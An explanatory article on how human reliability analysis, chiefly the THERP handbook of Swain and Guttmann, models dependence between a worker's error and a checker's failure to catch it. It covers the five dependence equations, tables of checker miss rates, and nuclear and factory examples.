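# Dependence between successive human checks in human reliability analysis

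## What does it mean for one human check to depend on another?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. Engineers developed it for weapons and nuclear power plants, where a risk assessment that covers only equipment leaves out the people who operate and repair it. HRA also covers the common precaution of having one person check another's work. Such a check lowers the chance that a mistake survives, but usually by less than multiplying their separate failure probabilities would suggest, because the checker tends to miss what the first person missed. Analysts use the term dependence for the extent to which failure at one task changes the chance of failure at the next. Dependence also affects checks in hospitals, forensic laboratories and organisations that have people review the work of AI systems.

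For example, a technician has to reopen a valve after servicing a pump, and leaves it shut 1 time in 100. A second person then inspects the valve, and checkers miss a valve in the wrong position 1 time in 10. Multiplying these rates gives 1 job in 1,000 that ends with the valve still shut and the error unnoticed. Whether this result is right depends on how the 1 in 10 figure was obtained.

### The probabilities involved

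The standard vocabulary comes from Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which defines the human error probability as the chance that a person will make an error when performing a given task. Where records exist, the analyst divides the number of errors of one type by the number of opportunities for it, so 3 valves left shut in 300 jobs give 0.01. Records seldom exist, and most of the handbook's figures are extrapolations or judgements. An "error" here is any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. The term does not imply blame, and it excludes sabotage, because the handbook covers people who mean to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

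Three versions of this probability matter. The basic human error probability belongs to a task considered alone, as if no other task existed. The conditional failure probability is the chance of failing at a task given that another task has already gone wrong. (Analysts also use a version conditional on the other task's success, which matters less for checking.) The joint failure probability is the chance that both fail, and for a technician and a checker it is

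joint failure probability = P(technician fails) × P(checker fails, given that the technician has failed).

This equation always holds, however the two people influence each other, because the second factor already includes any such influence. Independence is the additional claim that the checker's conditional failure probability equals his basic one.

Multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 10 to get 1 in 1,000 is correct if checkers miss 1 in 10 of the valves *that technicians have actually left shut*. If a plant had counted these valves over many years, along with the number that got past the checker, 0.1 would already be a conditional probability and the analyst could multiply by it directly. More often the figure comes from somewhere else, such as a trial in which an experimenter shuts valves at random, or a table of error rates for inspection in general. An analyst who multiplies by that figure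 is using a basic probability in place of a conditional one, which is valid only if the two errors are independent. If the true conditional probability is 0.5, the valve stays shut and unnoticed in 1 job in 200. If it is 1, the checker catches none of these valves and the answer is 1 in 100.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the range of dependence with one person who calibrates two different gauges, each with a basic error probability of 0.05. Under independence, the chance of getting the second gauge wrong is 0.05 whatever happened with the first. Under complete dependence, it is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. In an intermediate case, it might be 0.20 after a failure and 0.04 after a success. The overall error rate on the second gauge then barely changes, because the person usually gets the first gauge right, but the chance of getting both wrong rises from 0.0025 to 0.01. An analyst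 who has good data on each task separately but none on the pair can therefore miss the dependence.

Analysts usually lack data on checkers. Swain and Guttmann note that there may be data on how accurately a person performs a task but none on how accurately a colleague checks it. Squaring the error probability, on the assumption that the colleague is about as accurate as the first person, would be right only in a situation they call "most unusual". They think the opposite extreme, a checker who misses every error, is also unlikely, though less so.

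### Direct influence and common influence

Swain and Guttmann call dependence direct when the outcome of one task changes the conditions of the next. A failure may make the next task harder, or leave the person so anxious that he does it badly. It may also set off an alarm that makes him more careful. In the valve case, the checker might look less closely because he sees that the technician, a colleague he trusts, has signed for the valve on a checklist.

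Common-cause dependence arises when something shared affects both performances, such as stress, poor skill or an expectation of what the instruments will show. The first performance need not influence the second directly. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone who adds up his own tax return twice and has written a 3 that looks like an 8. If he reads it as an 8 the first time, he is likely to do so again.

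Some invented figures show how strong a common influence can be. Suppose that 1 job in 10 involves a valve with a misleading position indicator. On those jobs the technician leaves the valve shut 5.5 per cent of the time, and a checker would miss it 55 per cent of the time. On all other jobs the figures are 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent. Averaged over all jobs, the technician still fails 1 time in 100, and a checker whom someone tested on valves shut at random would still miss 1 in 10. For any one kind of valve, moreover, the two people fail quite independently of each other. Yet the joint failure probability is

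(0.1 × 0.055 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.005 × 0.05) = 0.00325,

or about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000. The misleading indicators affect a tenth of the jobs but produce 55 per cent of the technician's errors, so the checker meets most of the errors in just the place where he is worst at finding them.

Swain and Guttmann say that the distinction between direct and common-cause dependence is not very useful. A broken pipe carrying a caustic liquid can directly destroy the pipe beside it, but people seldom affect their own or each other's work in that way. A mistake on one task affects the next through what the person perceives or knows about the mistake and how they react to it, and in that sense almost all human dependence has a common cause. In practice, therefore, Swain and Guttmann looked at the conditions that shape performance, such as stress, training, equipment layout and written procedures,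 and judged the overall effect on the conditional probability without sorting dependence into types.

This seems right for calculating a probability, since the equation uses only the conditional probability, whatever its origin. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to improve the check. Hiding the technician's signature from the checker might remove the direct influence, but the misleading indicator would still be there.

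### Positive and negative dependence

Dependence is positive when failure by one person goes with a higher chance of failure by the next, as in all the cases so far except the alarm. It is negative when failure at one task makes failure at the next less likely, or when success at one makes failure at the next more likely. For example, people who have just made a mistake may take extra care, and a run of successes can make them overconfident. Rivalry between workers can also cause negative dependence.

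A check can also show negative dependence. Swain and Guttmann note that a checker may be more careful when he knows that a novice did the work. If novices make most of the errors and checkers examine novices' work most closely, the checker's conditional failure probability falls below his basic one, and multiplying the basic probabilities overstates the chance that both people fail. The handbook nevertheless models only positive dependence, because people in nuclear plants mostly cooperate and negative cases are relatively rare. It offers no measurements to support this judgement about plant culture, but leaving out negative dependence errs towards caution.

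*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) defines positive and negative dependence much as the handbook does, but describes the handbook's equations as being for negative dependence. The handbook clearly states that they are for positive dependence.

### The checker as a recovery factor

Most human errors in a plant do no harm, because something corrects them in time. For example, an operator may turn the wrong switch, notice, and turn it back, or may forget a step in a procedure and find that a later step can't be done without it. Swain and Guttmann call anything that prevents or compensates for the effect of an error a recovery factor, and they include a coworker who checks the work. They call this use of people human redundancy, by analogy with a spare pump.

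Classing the checker in this way means that his performance enters the calculation only after the first person has failed. If he is inattentive on a day when the valve is open, his inattention does no harm. His performance matters only when the valve is shut, so the value of his check depends on the conditional probability rather than on his general accuracy.

Analysts express that worth as credit, the reduction in estimated failure probability that they allow for a safeguard. In the valve case, they credit the checker with a tenfold reduction if the conditional failure probability is 0.1, a twofold reduction if it is 0.5, and no reduction if it is 1. An analyst who assumes independence without grounds gives too much credit and so underestimates the plant's risk.

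Credit also depends on when a check takes place. One of the handbook's worked examples has much the same numbers as the valve case. After a quarterly test of an emergency water supply, there is a 0.01 chance that someone leaves the main isolation valve in the wrong position and a 0.1 chance that nobody corrects the error at the time, so the chance that the valve stays wrong is 0.001. Two monthly checks follow before the next test, and each misses the error 1 time in 20. If the checks are independent, together they miss only 1 error in 400. Yet Swain and Guttmann calculate that they reduce the chance that the water supply is unavailable at a random moment only from 0.001 to about 0.0004. The reduction is small because the valve stays in the wrong position for a month before the first check, however independent the checkers are.

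### From Sandia to the handbook

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, grew out of weapons work at Sandia, a contractor to the United States Atomic Energy Commission. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) sets out the procedure. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that affect it, predicts an error rate for each, works out their effect on the system and recommends changes, then repeats the steps until the estimated effect of human error is acceptable. Swain's colleague L. W. Rook had devised the approach for errors in industrial production, and Swain extended it to military tasks in the field, using hypothetical examples to avoid problems of secrecy. Sandia had applied the general procedure to a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier.

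Swain and Guttmann then served as the human reliability analysts for the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, a government assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants. The study used the term "coupling" for dependence. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes two large valves that operators kept chained and padlocked shut. In a periodic test, the operator was supposed to open one valve, test that part of the system and close the valve before opening the other. The analysts suspected that an operator might sometimes save trouble by opening both at the start and closing both at the end, so that if he forgot to close one, he would forget the other too. They put the chance of forgetting a single valve at 0.01. The chance of forgetting both then had to lie between 0.0001, if the two acts were independent,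 and 0.01, if they were completely coupled. The analysts took the square root of the product of these bounds and got 0.001, ten times the figure for independent acts.

The analysts judged the dependence stronger for a technician who calibrates three amplifiers in a reactor's protection system. The probability that he would misread a setting and miscalibrate the first amplifier was 0.01. If he did, he had a 0.1 chance of repeating the mistake on the second, and if he repeated it there, he was certain to repeat it on the third. The probability of miscalibrating all three was therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001. If the errors had been independent, it would have been one in a million. The 0.1 was the analysts' estimate and had not been observed.

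Both examples concern successive acts by one person. The study treated the effect of a second person separately, as "personnel redundancy", but applied the same reasoning. It rated redundancy as high where two men calibrated a set of sensors together, then swapped roles and tested the result. It gave very little credit for a signature stating that someone had completed a procedure, because signing for a frequent task tends to become a formality.

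The handbook began as an expansion of this work. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that he and Guttmann had been working on it for two years, and lists "dependence (coupling)" first among their rules of human performance. The 1980 draft replaced the square-root method with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Its chapter on dependence still deals mainly with tasks that one person performs, so applying it to a checker is to some degree an extension.

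Reviewers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere examined the draft before the final version appeared in August 1983. In *Research Information Letter No. 140* (1984), Minogue, the commission's director of research, recommended it but warned users against unwarranted assumptions about its precision. He noted that some of its error probabilities were extrapolated from fields only marginally related to nuclear plants, including military weapons development. For example, Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors, so they relied on studies of factory inspectors and on their own experience in weapons production.

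## How does the THERP handbook turn dependence into numbers?

Swain and Guttmann prefer to take conditional failure probabilities from records rather than from a model. Without records, the analyst can judge the conditional probability directly from the nature of the tasks. The handbook also contains a model to help with that judgement. Its only inputs are the basic failure probability of the second task and a level of dependence.

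### The five equations

Dependence in this model is a continuum from zero to complete, and Swain and Guttmann mark five points on it. Each point has an equation that converts p, the basic failure probability of the second task, into the probability that the second task fails given that the first has failed. The last three columns of the table give the result for three values of p.

| Level of dependence | Conditional failure probability | Distance from p to 1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
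|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 5% | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 14.3% | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The handbook's five dependence equations did not change between the 1980 draft and the 1983 final version. They are numbered 7-14 to 7-18 in the draft and, according to Yang and Park (2026) in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, 10-14 to 10-18 in the final version. The handbook's reasoning and worked examples below are from the draft.

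The third column follows from a little algebra. The equation for low dependence is the same as p + (1 − p)/20, so the conditional probability lies one-twentieth of the way from p to 1. For moderate dependence the fraction is one-seventh, which Swain and Guttmann round to 15 per cent, and for high dependence it is one-half. Yang and Park combine all five equations into one:

conditional failure probability = p + a(1 − p),

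where a is the degree of dependence, written here as a fraction.

One way to picture this is that the second person repeats what the first person did, right or wrong, in a share a of all jobs and works independently in the rest. When the first person has failed, the second fails in all of the copied jobs and in a fraction p of the others, which gives the same expression, a + (1 − a)p. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, which Bell and Swain (1983) wrote to accompany the final edition, contains a similar idea. An analyst who is unsure of the level can estimate the percentage of the time that complete or zero dependence would apply, and then take the nearest level.

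In the shut valve example, the technician fails 1 time in 100 and the checker's basic failure probability is 0.1. The chance that the valve stays shut and unnoticed is 1 in 1,000 with zero dependence, about 1 in 690 with low dependence, 1 in 440 with moderate, 1 in 180 with high and 1 in 100 with complete dependence.

When p is small, the conditional failure probability depends almost entirely on the level of dependence. For basic probabilities of 0.01 or less, Swain and Guttmann suggest using 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for the three intermediate levels, and Bell and Swain repeat this shortcut with the same limit. Under high dependence, a checker misses half of his colleague's errors whether his basic failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If the model is right, a plant with good checkers gains much more by making them more independent than by making them more accurate.

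A matching set of equations covers success. If s is the basic probability of success on the second task, its probability after a success on the first is s, (1 + 19s)/20, (1 + 6s)/7, (1 + s)/2 or 1, as dependence rises from zero to complete. Most tasks in a nuclear plant have a basic success probability of at least 0.99, so the level of dependence changes this probability little. For example, if the basic failure probability is 0.01, high dependence lowers the chance of failing after a success to 0.005.

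The two sets of equations are consistent when both tasks have the same basic failure probability. In the example just given, the second task fails 50.5 per cent of the time after a failure and 0.5 per cent of the time after a success, which still comes to 1 per cent over all jobs. When the probabilities are unequal, the order of the tasks affects the joint failure probability. Swain and Guttmann take two tasks with high dependence and basic failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The joint failure probability is 0.005 if the less reliable task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. The 0.005 figure is five times the second task's basic failure probability, which would be impossible if 0.001 were that task's overall failure rate. In terms of the copying picture, the second task has taken on half of the first task's error rate. Swain and Guttmann regard the equations as valid even for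 such large differences, but add that basic probabilities in a problem of this kind are usually equal or within a factor of three of each other.

### Where the fractions came from

Zero and complete dependence have fixed values by definition, so Swain and Guttmann only had to choose values for the three levels between them. They considered several methods and judged each by whether its results seemed believable for work in a nuclear plant.

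The Reactor Safety Study used a square-root method to estimate moderate dependence, then applied the same method to the moderate and complete figures to estimate high dependence. It had no low level. For two tasks that each fail 1 time in 100, this method gives joint failure probabilities of 0.001 for moderate dependence and about 0.0032 for high dependence, while the handbook's equations give 0.0015 and 0.005. The gap widens as errors become rarer. When the basic probabilities are 0.001, the conditional probability under moderate dependence is 0.03 with the older method and 0.14 with the handbook's. Swain and Guttmann thought their replacement was easier to understand and more flexible, and they accepted that it would produce somewhat higher estimates of failure.

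Swain and Guttmann also tried a logarithmic scale, on which the conditional probability is p raised to the power of three-quarters for low dependence, one-half for moderate and one-quarter for high. When the two tasks have equal basic probabilities, this is the Reactor Safety Study's method with a low level added, though the draft does not point out the equivalence. They objected that the scale's joint probabilities were too small, and feared that analysts using them would often underestimate the influence of human error. Under low dependence, two successive tasks with basic probabilities of 0.003, the handbook's general figure for an error, would both fail only 4 times in 100,000 on this scale, compared with 16 in 100,000 under the equation they adopted.

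An earlier application divided the distance from p to 1 into four roughly equal parts, which put the conditional probabilities for rare errors at about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For two tasks that each fail 1 time in 100, moving from zero to low dependence then raised the joint probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000. Swain and Guttmann considered this increase much too large. With the fractions they chose instead, the probability rises to 6 in 10,000.

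But that argument depends on the value of p. For tasks that fail 1 time in 1,000, the joint probability under the adopted equations is 51 times higher at low dependence than at zero dependence, twice the jump that was the objection to equal quarters. Swain and Guttmann present this growth as an advantage. They had little confidence in very low error probabilities, and even less in the product of two of them under independence. In their view, low dependence is usually the more reasonable assumption in such cases, and it keeps the joint estimate from becoming implausibly low.

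The THERP handbook has no level between high and complete dependence because adding one would change little. The conditional probability is already at least 0.5 under high dependence, so an extra level could at most double the joint estimate.

Swain and Guttmann called the values interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem of finding a model that was both statistically sound and realistic about people. Yang and Park, who have since tried to estimate the fractions from simulator data, object that the values have no documented technical basis. The draft records a good deal of reasoning about which answers seem plausible, but none of it uses measurements of dependence.

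In an appendix to the draft, R. G. Easterling, a statistician at Sandia, proposed an alternative. The analyst lists the conditions that might affect both tasks, such as good, fair and poor operators, estimates the failure probabilities under each, and averages the joint probability over all of them. The calculation with misleading valve indicators in the previous section had the same form. To allow for direct influence within a condition, Easterling suggested multiplying the odds of the second failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing) by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, a basic probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.5, the same as under high dependence. A basic probability of 0.001 becomes only 0.09, so a very accurate checker would keep much of his advantage over a less accurate one. The analyst has to estimate many more numbers with this method, and Easterling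 expected that data would seldom be available for them.

### Three tasks in a row

The handbook's main worked example has three tasks with basic failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Dependence is low between the first and second tasks and high between the second and third.

The first task has nothing before it, so its failure probability stays at 0.001. If it fails, the second task fails with probability (1 + 19 × 0.003)/20, or 0.05285. If that fails too, the third fails with probability (1 + 0.005)/2, or 0.5025. The chance that all three fail is therefore

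0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025 = 0.0000266,

or about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the basic probabilities would give 1.5 in 100 million, which Swain and Guttmann call unbelievably low for most human activities. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 1,800. Low dependence at the first link contributes a factor of about 18, and high dependence at the second contributes 100.

The chance of getting all three tasks right changes much less, from 0.9910 without dependence to 0.9937 with these levels of it. The probability of at least one error therefore falls from 0.9 per cent to 0.6 per cent, because errors that cluster affect fewer sequences.

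The draft's model simplifies the third step by assuming that the chance of failing the third task depends only on what happened on the second. That chance is 0.5025 whether the first task went well or badly. Swain and Guttmann concede that this assumption is "not entirely valid", but argue that the immediately preceding task usually has the most influence and that finer distinctions make little sense when the basic probabilities are so uncertain.

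The simplification could matter more than they allow when there is a series of checks. In the example with the misleading indicators, the checker missed 33 per cent of the valves that the technician had left shut. A second checker with the same weaknesses would miss 52 per cent of the valves that the first checker missed, because errors that two people have already missed come overwhelmingly from the jobs with misleading indicators. An analyst who used 33 per cent for every later check would overestimate how many errors the later checkers would catch.

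### Choosing a level

The equations are easy to apply once the analyst has chosen a level, but Swain and Guttmann offer only guidelines for choosing it. They think it is relatively easy to recognise zero or complete dependence and much harder to tell the three intermediate levels apart. Low dependence suits cases where the influence is clearly above zero but not by much, and it also gives some protection when the analyst has not studied the tasks in detail. High dependence means that performance on one task very substantially affects performance on the next. Moderate dependence is for cases that fit neither description.

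Dependence increases as tasks get closer together in time and space. Two controls that sit side by side, or that an operator handles at about the same moment, should be assigned a higher level of dependence than two at opposite ends of a plant. Dependence also increases with functional relatedness, by which Swain and Guttmann mean how far the operator himself sees two items as one unit. In one plant, one step of the written procedure tells him to open a pair of valves, and he typically reaches for both switches together. If he forgets one, he will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete.

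This judgement applies only to forgetting. Complete dependence would normally also fit errors in turning the switches if both turn clockwise, but probably not if they are mirror images. Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between an operator's misreadings of separate instruments. They would assume high or complete dependence if two meters were side by side, their pointers normally lined up, and the plant's policy was to read both at once. The analyst therefore has to choose a level for each type of error as well as for each pair of tasks.

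Dependence between two people increases with their similarity in status, training, responsibility and many social and psychological respects. Swain and Guttmann think both zero and complete dependence are unlikely for two people. For rare errors, the remaining levels give a conditional probability of 0.05 to 0.5 that a checker will miss the other person's error, depending on the level the analyst chooses.

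An analyst who is unsure which of two levels of dependence to use should choose the higher one, and should reconsider the choice if the joint failure probability seems suspiciously low. Choosing the higher level is cautious when harm requires every task in a series to fail, as when a person makes an error and a checker misses it. If success requires every task to go right, choosing the higher level makes the estimate less cautious.

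Swain and Guttmann show both effects with three valves that someone has to restore after maintenance. The system works if the third valve and at least one of the other two work. Each piece of equipment has a 0.001 probability of failing, and the person has a 0.01 probability of making an error on each valve. High dependence between the three acts raises the probability of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. If the error probability for the third valve is 0.05 instead, high dependence lowers the probability of system failure from 0.051 to 0.038 (or to 0.033 without the rounding in the draft's tables). It falls because the third valve has no backup, and a person who has just dealt correctly with the second is more likely to deal correctly with the third.

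Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels more fully with an income tax example. A person who takes his records to a tax firm may give it a wrong but believable figure for his expenses. The firm can't detect the error, so dependence is complete. If he also fills in his own return separately, there is zero dependence between his errors in arithmetic or interpretation and the firm's.

A self-employed person may check his own sums. Dependence is high if he immediately adds each column from top to bottom again, and low if he adds it from bottom to top instead. Low dependence is still not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in either direction. If the basic probability of an error is 0.01, he would repeat an error about half the time under high dependence and about 1 time in 17 under low dependence.

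He may also wait 24 hours and redo the work without looking at the previous day's. Swain and Guttmann then assume zero dependence for arithmetic, since he will probably have forgotten the calculations. (This would not hold if the misleading 3 were in the records that he starts from on both days.) But they would still assign high or complete dependence for an ambiguous instruction on the form, because he is likely to read it the same way again. An analyst who assigns a single level of dependence to the whole check therefore has to know which errors matter.

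Bell and Swain turn the guidelines into a sequence of decisions. The analyst first asks whether there is any dependence, and then whether it is complete. If it is somewhere in between, the analyst chooses low when the situation seems much closer to zero dependence, high when it seems very close to complete dependence, and moderate when he can't say either. Their one numerical example is muddled. They assign high dependence when the second task succeeds half the time after the first has succeeded. For a task that normally succeeds 99 per cent of the time, that would be strong negative dependence. One-half fits high dependence only as the probability of failing the second task after failing the first.

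In one worked example, a control room is dealing with a small leak of reactor coolant. One operator watches the displays and works the panels while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the man on the telephone will mostly rely on the operator at the panels but will catch about half of his errors, so they assign high dependence. The basic probability of misreading the pressure chart is 0.006, which they multiply by five for stress to get 0.03. If the first operator misreads the chart, the probability that the second also fails is (1 + 0.03)/2, or 0.515. The second operator therefore roughly halves the probability of an uncorrected misreading, from 0.03 to about 0.015. If the two operators were independent, he would reduce it more than thirtyfold, to 0.0009.

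SPAR-H, a later, simplified method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, takes its error probabilities from THERP and keeps the five equations unchanged, but it sets the level of dependence with a lookup table. The analyst answers questions about crew, time, location and whether the second task comes with additional cues, then reads the level from the table. Kelly and Boring (2009) reproduce the worksheet in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the commission.

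| Crew and timing | Same location | Different location |
|---|---|---|
| Same crew, close in time | Complete | High |
| Same crew, not close in time | High, or moderate with additional cues | Moderate, or low with additional cues |
| Different crew, close in time | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different crew, not close in time | Low | Low |

Two analysts who agree on the facts will reach the same level with this table, which the handbook's guidelines can't guarantee. But the table ignores the type of error, and it can be severe. If a crew member inspects a valve on the spot, minutes after a colleague from the same crew has worked on it, the table assigns complete dependence, so the inspection gets no credit. The worksheet also partly corrects the simplification about preceding tasks by requiring at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the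 fourth. The same rule applies to a third or fourth checker.

### When the authors set the model aside

Swain and Guttmann did not use their own equations for every problem. In the draft, they return to the calibration case from the Reactor Safety Study, in which the chance of missetting three devices in a row was 0.001, and explain the judgements behind that figure.

The draft attributes the errors to the technician setting up his test equipment wrongly, perhaps by selecting the wrong resistance. The first device then appears to need adjustment, and he adjusts it without suspecting a mistake. When the second device also appears to need adjustment, he usually becomes suspicious, rechecks his equipment and finds the mistake. There is a 0.1 chance that he adjusts the second device anyway, and if he does, he will not become suspicious at the third.

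For a basic probability of 0.01, the equations give 0.06 for low dependence and 0.15 for moderate dependence, so the judged figure of 0.1 is close to what they would have produced at that step. Swain and Guttmann still thought the model did not adequately cover how these tasks interact. Each wrong adjustment in this sequence is also a clue that something is wrong, whereas in most sequences one failure makes the next more likely, or at least gives no warning of it. They trusted their direct estimate more, and they advise analysts always to use the estimate they trust most.

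The THERP handbook then separates small miscalibrations from large ones, assuming for illustration that a faulty setup produces each half the time. Small ones look like the ordinary variation that a technician expects to correct occasionally, so the earlier figures stand. A large one should alert him at once. He accepts the first large adjustment only 1 time in 10. If he does, he accepts the second only 1 time in 100, and if he accepts that too, he always accepts the third. The chance that he misses a large miscalibration through all three adjustments is therefore 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a small one.

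With these figures, the probability of missetting all three devices falls to about 0.0005, half the original estimate. Small miscalibrations account for 99 per cent of that probability.

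## How much credit does the handbook give a checker?

For most checks on another person's work, Swain and Guttmann use direct estimates instead of the five dependence equations. A table in the 1980 draft gives the probability that a checker misses an error for different kinds of check. The table covers only checks by a second person. Swain and Guttmann give little or no credit for checking one's own work, and they leave the analyst to judge each case.

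### The table of checkers' failure probabilities

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Hands-on check that involves special measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
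| Second checker of a routine task | 0.5 | none given |
| Reader who also checks, in a two-person team | 0.5 | none given |

The upper bound of 0.5 for hands-on checks is probably a misprint for 0.05. It is fifty times the estimate, and no other bound in the table is more than five times its estimate. The ranges are judgements. Bell and Swain explain that those in the final edition run roughly from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the conditions an analyst might meet, and are not statistical confidence limits.

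The credit for a check therefore varies widely. A hands-on check cuts surviving errors a hundredfold, a routine check with a checklist cuts them tenfold, and a colleague who reads out the instructions while watching the work only halves them. All the figures assume that the checker can see the state of the equipment directly, without interpretation, and that the check actually takes place. The table refers analysts to other chapters for valve positions and walk-around inspections of the plant.

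The figure of 0.10 comes from the Reactor Safety Study, and Swain and Guttmann kept it because they had found no data that justified changing it. They derived the next two figures from it. They doubled it for routine checks without written materials, because a checker without a list is especially likely to overlook something. They halved it for special checks, reasoning that people are more alert when a colleague asks them to look at something outside the usual routine.

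Hands-on checking gets the lowest figure because it is almost like doing the task again. The checker takes his own measurement and performs about as well as the original worker. The reader in a two-person team is at the other extreme. During a calibration, for example, he reads each instruction aloud and his partner carries it out and answers. He is also supposed to notice mistakes, but Swain and Guttmann regard this checking as passive and assume high dependence between the two.

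The 1983 edition kept the estimate of 0.05 for special checks but raised its upper bound from 0.10 to 0.25, as Bell and Swain's worked examples show. For the misuse of checklists, it kept the estimate of 0.5 and raised the upper bound from 0.9 to 1.

### The evidence from factories

The factory studies that Swain and Guttmann used in place of data from nuclear plants appeared between 1958 and 1975. The inspectors in them found between 30 and 90 per cent of the defects. They did worst when defects were rare (1 per cent of items or fewer), when they only looked on instead of taking an active part in production, and when each item could have several kinds of defect instead of one or a few well-defined ones.

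A checker who misses 1 error in 10 matches the best of these inspectors. Swain and Guttmann defend that figure by arguing that checking in a nuclear plant is usually less passive than assembly-line inspection, and that the checker usually knows exactly what he is looking for. Both points are reasonable, but neither accounts for how rare errors are. The handbook itself estimates most error rates in plant tasks at 1 per cent or less, and inspectors performed worst when defects were that rare. An inspector who finds 30 per cent of defects has a miss rate of 0.7, which is above even the upper bound of 0.5 for a routine check with written materials. The factory studies therefore support the belief that checkers miss many errors, but they give little reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.3 or 0.5.

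### Does the 0.10 already include dependence?

Swain and Guttmann explain a checker's failures mainly by what he expects to see. If he believes the operator's work is reliable, he assumes this work is correct, so he may look straight at a clearly visible error that needs no interpretation and still not see it. If he is more careful because a novice did the work, the analyst may use a failure probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10.

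A checker's trust in the first person is a form of dependence, and the handbook has equations for dependence. An analyst might therefore take 0.10 as the checker's basic failure probability and apply those equations, getting 0.23 for moderate dependence or 0.55 for high dependence. If the 0.10 already allows for the checker's trust, the analyst has counted it twice in either case.

The handbook's reasoning suggests that the figures in its table already account for the checker's expectations. The table gives the chance of failing to detect an error, so it applies only once an error exists. The factory studies likewise measured the share of existing defects that inspectors found. Swain and Guttmann discuss the checker's expectations in the passage where they derive the figures. When those expectations change, as with a novice, they choose a different figure from the table but keep the same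 level of dependence.

A worked example by Bell and Swain is stronger evidence, because it shows how the method's own developers used the table. An operator tests an emergency diesel generator every month and must leave it set to start automatically. Bell and Swain estimate a probability of about 0.009 that he leaves it in the wrong mode. They then add a second operator, whom the supervisor tells to look at the switch soon after the test. This check can fail in three ways:

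- The supervisor forgets to order it (0.01).
- The second operator forgets to carry it out (0.001).
- The second operator looks at the switch and doesn't notice that it is wrong (0.05).

Together these give a failure probability of about 0.06, so the check reduces the chance of an uncorrected error by a factor of 17. Bell and Swain warn that a checker ordinarily achieves less, and that this one does so well because his supervisor has given him a specific spoken instruction.

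Bell and Swain enter zero for this check in their worksheet's dependence column, but the 0.05 chance of not noticing the error already includes dependence. They explain that it is this high because the checker strongly expects the switch to be in the right position, and so tends to see it there. The zero is therefore consistent with the handbook's view that zero dependence between two people is unlikely. If Bell and Swain had also applied the equation for moderate dependence, the chance of not noticing would have risen to 0.19 and the benefit of the check would have fallen from a factor of 17 to about 5.

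The figures in the checker table are therefore best read as conditional failure probabilities, and an analyst who uses one should multiply by it directly. The equations apply when the analyst instead knows how often the second person would get the task itself wrong, as in Bell and Swain's control room example.

The 0.10 figure accounts for ordinary trust between colleagues, but not for every cause of error they might share. If a misleading indicator or an ambiguous instruction caused the first error, the checker's chance of missing it may be much higher than 0.10. The table excludes many such cases because it applies only when the checker has nothing to interpret. For those cases, the analyst has to estimate the conditional probability in some other way, or start from the basic probability of misreading the indicator and choose a level of dependence.

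### Second and third checkers

Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers of a routine task, so the second checker misses half of the errors that the first missed. (The exact equation gives 0.55 for a basic probability of 0.10, but they round it to 0.5.) If a technician makes an error 1 time in 100, one checker reduces the chance of an uncorrected error to 1 in 1,000, and a second reduces it to 1 in 2,000. They give no credit for a third checker, so adding more people doesn't lower the estimate further.

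Their reason is motivation, since the second and later checkers don't expect to find anything wrong and may regard the assignment as "make-work". Swain and Guttmann knew of no study of repeated checking in nuclear plants, but they cite an experiment that Harris and Chaney reported in 1969. Experienced inspectors at an electronics assembly plant examined products repeatedly. The first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and the second and third each found about 15 per cent more. Later inspections were much less effective, and after the sixth the inspectors found essentially nothing new.

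The first inspection missed 55 of every 100 defects. If the 15 per cent figures are shares of all the defects, the second inspection found 15 of those 55 and missed 73 per cent of them, and the third found 15 of the remaining 40 and missed 63 per cent. If the inspections had been independent, each would have missed 55 per cent of the remaining defects, and the three together would have found 83 per cent of all the defects instead of 75.

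These results support the assumption that successive checks are dependent. With a basic probability of 0.55, the handbook's equations give 0.61 for moderate dependence and 0.78 for high dependence. The second inspection was closer to high dependence, and the third was very close to moderate. The results don't support a limit of two checkers, because the third inspection still found more than a third of the remaining defects.

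Swain and Guttmann don't claim that the experiment proves their rule. They note that the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and saw it as a challenge, whereas a third checker in a plant has no such incentive. They make an exception for abnormal circumstances that everyone recognises as important. The two-checker limit is therefore a judgement about morale in routine work, and it is stricter than the only experiment they cite on repeated checks would suggest.

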